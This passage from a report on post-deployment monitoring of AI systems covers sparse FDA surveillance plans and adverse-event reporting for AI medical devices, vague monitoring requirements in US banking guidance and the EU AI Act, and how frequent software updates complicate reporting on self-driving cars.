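Few operators have published plans for this kind of monitoring. In a June 2025 position paper, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues cite an earlier review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Those tools were registered before mid-2025, so the share may have changed since. Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, although FDA guidelines emphasise statistically valid monitoring of performance in use.

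For medical devices, the labels are poor as well as late. Reports of harm go into an FDA database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined its reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found much of the information missing, inaccurate or vague. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of AI devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% were recalled. At least some devices were therefore recalled without any reported adverse event, and an operator who relied on such reports would have missed them.

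According to Solozobov, US banking guidance and the EU AI Act require monitoring but do not specify what evidence is adequate. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, requires banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, but does not define adequate evidence for the months before those outcomes are known. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale in proportion to the risk, once the Act's duties for such systems take effect.

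If self-driving cars were updated weekly, as the shuttles were, even the monthly reports that California now requires for them would each combine data from about four versions of the controller.
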